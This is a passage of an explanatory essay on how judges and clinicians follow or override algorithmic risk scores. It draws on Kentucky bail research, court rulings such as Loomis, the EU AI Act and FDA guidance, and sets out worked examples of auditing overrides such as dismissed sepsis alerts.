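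Banning overrides might not remove the gap, because the recommendations may be unequal too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* found that a machine-learning model for New York City recommended release for white defendants eight percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, even though the model did not use race. In Virginia, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the low-risk label than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, partly because the tool counted unemployment and being unmarried. In simulations there, however, strict adherence clearly lengthened Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants' under only one of the four definitions.

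### Kentucky's recommendations as cover

Judges may also follow or override a recommendation because of how the decision could affect them personally. Kentucky offers an unusually clear test of this because judges there had risk scores before they had recommendations. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?*, the state has scored defendants since 1976. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same.

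In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. A pretrial officer phoned the judge, described the case and gave the risk level, and the judge decided within minutes. To reject the new recommendation, the judge only had to give a brief reason, a few words long.

The recommendation to release without money bail covered about 90 per cent of defendants, although judges had been releasing only 32 per cent that way. The law set the cutoff at 14 points on a scale from 0 to 24, whereas a cutoff of four would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient at the same predicted risk.

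Judges partly complied. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, but barely changed among high-risk defendants. Near the line between moderate and high risk, the increase was 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16 per cent, or about 40 per cent.

The scores themselves might explain part of this, because officers did not have to mention the risk level before the law and some judges may not have heard it. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the upper line. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people with no risk factors who were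 charged only with a misdemeanour, and judges hardly needed a label to know that these people were low risk.

If judges already knew the risk, Albright argues, they changed their decisions because a recommendation reduces the penalty they face for a mistake. In her model, a judge who releases someone without money bail loses reputation if that person commits misconduct, and a judge who demands bail faces a penalty if the person stays in jail. Suppose the penalty for misconduct after a lenient decision is five times the penalty for jailing somebody, and half of those who must post bail stay in jail. If the penalty for jailing somebody is 1, the expected penalty for demanding bail is 0.5 and the expected penalty for leniency is five times the risk of misconduct, so the judge is lenient only when that risk is below 10 per cent. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, the penalty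 for misconduct might be only half as large. The cut-off then rises to 20 per cent, although the judge's forecast is the same.

Albright's explanation, that the recommendations protected judges from blame, fits what Esthappan's judges said about public pressure, but the Kentucky data don't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason. Albright tested her explanation against the idea that recommendations only convey information about risk, and her results count strongly against that idea. They do much less to distinguish her explanation from the other two.

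Other evidence makes it more believable that risk scores protect judges from blame. Virginia also adopted a tool for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for people with higher scores and recommended no reductions. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, report that sentences rose for sexual assault but fell for rape, by about 24 per cent in the draft. The researchers suspect that a low score gave judges a defence if a lenient sentence went wrong, and several judges had told them so. The tool ranked offenders without estimating how likely they were to reoffend, so judges could not have learned from it that rapists in general were less dangerous than they had thought.

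Judges can also seek cover by following the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The increase apparently didn't come from judges getting better at recognising when the algorithm was right.

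The cover that a lenient recommendation gives judges also doesn't benefit all defendants equally. According to Albright's slides on the Kentucky research, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

### When disagreement has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what happens when a recommendation becomes a default that is costly to leave. Let n be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and m the harm of releasing someone who then commits misconduct. A judge who wants to minimise harm should detain when the risk is above

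n/(n + m).

Now suppose the tool recommends detention, and the judge will suffer an extra personal cost, k, if she releases the defendant and it goes badly. She will detain when the risk is above

n/(n + m + k).

With n at 1, m at 3 and k at 2, the cut-off falls from 25 to 17 per cent. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 100 defendants, but the judge puts each one's risk at 20 per cent after considering the recommendation and everything else she knows. Releasing them would lead to 20 cases of misconduct, a harm of 60, while detaining them would mean 80 needless detentions, a harm of 80. She still detains them because 20 per cent is above the lowered cut-off, so anything she noticed in their favour has no effect on her decision.

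The k in the model could represent a fear of audits or bad publicity. If the judge treats the recommended action as the starting point, k could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who orders a test she thinks unnecessary because she fears missing a diagnosis the algorithm warned about. Albright quotes a school therapist who felt this pressure after a tool labelled a student high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

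McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can be worse than none, because the decisions it distorts may do more harm than its information prevents. They suggest that designers recommend the action that is harder to reject less often, or withhold a recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. In the example, a tool that gave no recommendation for borderline defendants would leave the judge free to use what she knew.

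The main difficulty with this remedy is that people read meaning into the absence of a recommendation. Virginia's judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher. In Kentucky, where the law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, judges treated them much as before. A court would have to find out how its own judges react.

The model also assumes that a judge weighs the two harms correctly until the tool distorts that judgment. In Albright's account, judges already worry too much about mistakes that the public can see, so a recommendation to release may correct a distortion instead of creating one. A designer therefore needs to know how judges are already biased.

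### Which reasons to permit

Youth is the strongest reason other than risk to override a score at sentencing. A risk score cannot measure blame, and a court that forbade leniency to the young would let a forecast replace the old principle that young people are less to blame for their crimes. The objection to leniency is that some of the young people whom judges spare will commit crimes that jail would have prevented. Leniency also depends on which judge a defendant gets.

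A legislature could answer the second objection with a more lenient cut-off for people under 23. The score would stay accurate as a forecast, and every young defendant would benefit from the same rule. But a fixed rule would treat an immature 24-year-old as an adult and a calculating 22-year-old as a youth, so judges would still need some discretion to depart from it. Where the law lets judges consider only risk at bail hearings, the legislature would have to change the law before they could be more lenient because of a defendant's youth.

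Unemployment and family ties are harder to assess as reasons for overriding a score. A judge may reasonably pity someone who sold drugs because he had no work, or hesitate to separate a mother from her children. But these are also judgements about whose life deserves protection, and in Virginia both married and unemployed people got somewhat shorter sentences than others with the same score. A court that permits such reasons should expect judges to sympathise more with some social groups than with others. Race can never be a permitted reason, but a list of permitted reasons will not stop it from influencing decisions, because no judge will give race as the reason.

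Fear of blame is not a legitimate reason to jail anyone, but a court might still want to use that fear. Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient while leaving them discretion, perhaps by letting them share responsibility with the legislature. The objection is that nobody may then feel responsible for the decision. A recommendation that shields judges from blame only when they are lenient, as Kentucky's did, at least avoids giving them an excuse to detain people before an election.

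In hospitals, the most important reasons for overriding a score are the patient's own wishes. A doctor may accept that a patient has a high risk of dying and still withhold an aggressive treatment because the patient has refused it. She should not have to justify this kind of override on grounds of accuracy. However, she could mistake her own view of a life worth living for the patient's, so a hospital can reasonably require that she has asked the patient. A doctor who follows the recommendation and orders an unnecessary test to protect herself from a lawsuit is harder to catch, because nobody will ask her why she followed it.

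## Recording overrides and learning from outcomes

Courts and lawmakers have begun to set rules for people who use risk scores. The rules mostly warn against trusting a score too much. They seldom require anyone to check later whether following or overriding the score was right.

### What two state supreme courts require of judges

The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges connected to a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and called him "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis appealed, partly because the developer keeps the formula secret, so he could not check it.

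The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

Presentence reports that include COMPAS scores must warn in writing that the tool has no Wisconsin validation study, that its formula is secret, and that studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. They must also state that the tool was intended for the corrections department, not sentencing courts, and that its scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.

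Indiana's highest court had reached a similar position six years earlier. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Justice Dickson (2010) wrote for a unanimous court that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and should not set the length of a sentence. A judge may use it to decide how the person serves the sentence, for example when designing probation. The rule also covers low scores. In a companion case, the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial court should have counted his fairly low score in his favour, and the high court referred him to its Malenchik ruling.

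Both courts set a limit that is hard to apply. Wisconsin judges may use a low score to divert someone from prison, and Indiana judges may use scores in deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence. But a judge who diverts low scorers and imprisons high scorers has used the score to decide who goes to prison.

The Indiana court also rejected the objection that a score duplicates other evidence, because presentence reports often repeat things. That makes sense as a rule about what a judge may look at, but it doesn't stop a judge from counting the same fact twice. Malenchik's judge told him that his score was high and then that his criminal history, which is one of the areas the score covers, showed "a complete disregard of other people".

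### Whether such rules change more than the wording

The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but a judge defending a sentence has a reason to say so, and people are poor at reconstructing what influenced them. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, which suggests that a judge could have avoided the appeal by reading the score without mentioning it.

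Judges can also easily name independent factors. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a defendant with a high score will usually have a record that the judge can cite instead.

The written cautions have a different weakness. They are the same for every defendant, so they might persuade a judge to give all COMPAS scores less weight, but they can't help the judge work out which scores to doubt. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, but she didn't say how much weight counts as relying. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would at least make judges think about the tool, though they could paste the same paragraph into every case. She also reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got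 few answers.

A state could use its sentencing records to test its rules. Suppose that before the cautions were introduced, judges imprisoned 60 per cent of people just above the cut-off for "high risk" and 45 per cent of similar people just below it, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the gap is the same a year later, although every transcript now lists independent factors, only the wording has changed. If it has shrunk to 5 points, judges are giving the label less weight.

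Giving a score less weight doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The Wisconsin opinion cites the corrections department's expectation that staff will disagree with a score in about 10 per cent of cases, and treats this as a safeguard. Federal probation officers changed the risk level in almost exactly that share of cases, and the changes based on their own judgement made the predictions worse.

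### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act has similar aims but puts most of the duty on suppliers. *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires suppliers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. That form must also let these people "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

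These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as law enforcement and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a court could keep an older tool unchanged until then.

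*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias, and argues that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a hospital could buy a system with excellent instructions but give its doctors only two minutes per alert. The amended law also requires less of employers, who previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI and now must take measures to support it.

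Warning people about over-reliance may also address the wrong mistake. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study already gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and such a warning could have led them to give even less.

### When clinicians must be able to check the advice

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. A 2016 law exempts some programs, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To be exempt, software must let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. It also may not analyse medical images or continuous signals, so monitors that continuously read a baby's heart rate aren't exempt.

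The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but its examples show which programs the agency intends to regulate. According to Innolitics' transcript *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if the prediction is for an event in the next 24 hours.

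Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's position that a professional may be unable to review the basis for advice when a decision is time-critical, a term the FDA has not defined. The National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. A warning of sepsis within four hours, like Duke's, would probably count as time-critical.

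This rule can change what a company puts on the screen, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether doctors read it. The clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alert had little time to study the measurements it starred.

### When an outcome changes how staff see an old score

Staff sometimes reinterpret earlier scores once they know the outcome, which Maiers calls retroactive reconditioning. In her example, a clinician called Bonnie described infants who deteriorated after staff had explained away their raised scores. "Looking back the Horizon score was elevated," Bonnie said. Staff saw those scores and the earlier symptoms as part of an infection only after other signs revealed it.

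Bonnie's new reading may be correct, but it may also be influenced by hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was.

Staff who rely on memory can struggle to judge whether they were right to override a score, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 infants have scores that stay high for days, and staff explain away every one. Six of the 200 develop an infection, as do four of the other 800. Looking back at the ten infections, staff see that six followed a persistently high score and may conclude that they ignored a clear warning. But the other 194 infants with such scores stayed well. The risk was 3 per cent after a persistently high score, compared with 0.5 per cent for the other infants. That difference is a good reason to examine the higher-risk infants more often, but not to give all 200 antibiotics.

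Staff can work this out only if somebody also counts the 194 babies who stayed well, and nobody holds meetings to review those cases. Still, nurses see both kinds of mistake, with false alarms every week and an occasional collapse, so one experience can temper the other.

### Why judges hear about only one kind of mistake

Judges get much more one-sided feedback. Suppose two judges each have 100 defendants with a 20 per cent risk of a new arrest. The first releases all of them, and 20 are arrested again. The second detains all of them, including 80 who would not have been arrested again. The first judge may hear about the worst of the 20 arrests from a prosecutor or a reporter, but the second hears nothing about the 80 unnecessary detentions, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

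If judges become stricter whenever they hear about a mistake, this feedback can never make them more lenient. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges released fewer people for a while after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

A court can easily correct part of this imbalance by reporting successes. It could send a judge a note saying, "You released 40 people with this score. Of these, 33 came to every hearing and had no new arrest." The court can't tell a judge which of the people in jail would have behaved well, but it can use a method like Angelova and colleagues' to estimate how many would have.

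### A record that people can learn from

To learn from an override, a court or hospital needs to know what the reader thought at the time. The table gives two invented entries.

| | Sepsis alert | Pretrial hearing |
|---|---|---|
| View before seeing the score | Asthma attack, sepsis unlikely | Release with text reminders |
| Score | 20 per cent, at 2 pm | 5 out of 6 for missing court |
| Decision | Dismiss, examine again at 4 pm | Release, against the recommendation |
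| Fact that justified it | Fast pulse began after an asthma drug | Missed both hearings while in hospital |
| Already in the score? | Pulse yes, drug no | Missed hearings yes, reason no |
| What happened | No antibiotics, no sepsis within 48 hours | Came to every hearing |

The first row shows whether the score changed anything. It also protects against hindsight bias if the reader fills it in before the outcome is known. Asking what the score already contains would have shown that many of the probation officers' overrides for drug problems counted those problems twice. The last row should include treatment or release conditions, because these affect the outcome.

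Staff need to fill in the same form when they follow the score. Otherwise nobody can compare the overrides with anything.

The main objection to recording reasons is the time it takes. Garrett and Monahan report that a federal appeals court refused to make judges in Harris County, Texas, explain in writing why they denied release or bail, because the county would have had to produce 50,000 opinions a year. One Virginia judge estimated that written reasons would take three to ten minutes a case, which for 50,000 cases is between 2,500 and 8,300 hours. A form that takes 30 seconds would need about 420 hours. If the form had tick boxes that named facts about the case, the answers would also be easier to analyse than the "flight risk" that some Kentucky judges wrote.

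People will write defensively if they expect somebody to use the record against them, and some of Duke's doctors were already worried about lawsuits. A hospital might get more honest entries by keeping them out of disciplinary files and reporting results for whole wards.

Garrett and Monahan want continuing outside checks, with judicial review and data that independent researchers can use. They note that federal law already requires regular audits of how consistently prison staff carry out risk assessments. Consistency is useful to check, but it is a low standard because staff can agree and still be wrong.

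### An audit of dismissed sepsis alerts

Hospitals have an advantage over courts here, because staff can see what happens to a patient after they dismiss an alert.

Suppose a hospital collects 200 alerts with the same score. Staff accepted 100 of them, and 25 of those patients developed sepsis. They dismissed the other 100, and six of those patients did. The risk across all 200 was 15.5 per cent. Learning that staff dismissed an alert lowers the estimate to 6 per cent, so they must have noticed something the score missed.

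The likelihood ratio measures how strong a dismissal is as evidence about whether a patient has sepsis. Staff dismissed the alerts of 6 of the 31 patients with sepsis (19 per cent) and 94 of the 169 without it (56 per cent), a ratio of about 0.35. If sepsis had developed in 15 of the 100 patients whose alerts staff dismissed and 16 of the 100 whose alerts they accepted, the ratio would be close to 1, and staff would have done about as well by dismissing alerts at random.

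A dismissal can be informative and still be a mistake. If the hospital thinks any patient with a 5 per cent risk needs a blood test, the dismissed patients should have had one.

The comparison works only among patients with the same score. Suppose staff dismiss 90 of 100 alerts at a 20 per cent risk and 10 of 100 at a 40 per cent risk, choosing at random within each group. An auditor who pools the groups will find that 22 per cent of patients whose alerts were dismissed developed sepsis, against 38 per cent of those whose alerts were accepted. This difference arises only because staff dismissed more of the lower-risk alerts, so it is not evidence that they noticed anything the score missed.

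Treatment also distorts the comparison, usually by making staff look worse than they are. Suppose staff have no special insight, and 16 of the 100 patients in each group would develop sepsis without early treatment. If antibiotics prevent 10 of the 16 cases among the accepted patients, the audit will record sepsis in 6 per cent of accepted patients and 16 per cent of dismissed ones, and staff will appear to have dismissed the wrong people. The gap between 6 and 25 per cent in the original example could therefore understate how well staff chose.

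Testing can have the opposite effect. Suppose staff test one group of patients and dismiss another, and 16 patients in each group have sepsis. If staff find 15 of the cases in the tested group but only 8 in the dismissed group, they will seem to have dismissed patients with a lower risk of sepsis when they did not. A hospital could reduce this problem by giving a random sample of the dismissed patients the same tests as the tested group. A reviewer who doesn't know what staff decided could then apply one definition of sepsis to every patient.

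Small numbers are the most common difficulty. With 100 patients in each group, a gap between rates of 6 and 25 per cent would rarely arise by chance. With 16 in each group, the same percentages would mean one case in one group and four in the other, and a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in three if staff dismissed alerts at random. Records for individual nurses are even less reliable. If a nurse dismisses 20 alerts a year and each of those patients has a 6 per cent risk, the chance that none of them develops sepsis is 29 per cent, so many nurses would have a perfect record by luck.

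The reasons staff record can make the audit more useful. Suppose staff dismissed 60 of the 100 alerts because the score was usual for that patient, and one of those patients developed sepsis. They dismissed the other 40 because the patient looked well, and five of those patients developed sepsis. The second group's risk is 12.5 per cent, not far below the 15.5 per cent for all patients with that score. This would suggest that "usual for this patient" is a good reason to dismiss an alert and "looks well" is a weak one. Because there were only six cases of sepsis, the hospital should check the pattern against next year's alerts before asking staff to change their practice.

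### Training, required reasons and feedback

The evidence on whether training improves how professionals read scores is discouraging, though mostly indirect. The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study did not use the tool's explanations even after a presentation, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study still treated the AI's predictions as independent evidence after a briefing on it. Neither study compared trained readers with a randomly chosen untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

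Requiring reasons for overrides has a better record of changing decisions. Kentucky's judges became more lenient once they had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation to release, but the recommendation was also new, so the effect of the requirement is unclear. Most of the Virginia judges surveyed expected such a rule to work, although most also opposed it.

With practice, the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed deferred to their software more, while the University of Virginia staff who used HeRO deferred to it less. Both groups may have been learning from outcomes, but neither study shows that their judgement became more accurate.

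A hospital could test whether feedback helps staff judge alerts by sending the results of its alert audit to a randomly chosen half of its wards and comparing them with the other wards a year later. If the feedback works, the difference in sepsis rates between accepted and dismissed alerts with the same score should be larger on the wards that received it, once the hospital has adjusted for treatment and testing. The hospital could not tell from the number of accepted alerts alone, because that number would also rise if the audit had only made staff afraid to dismiss them.
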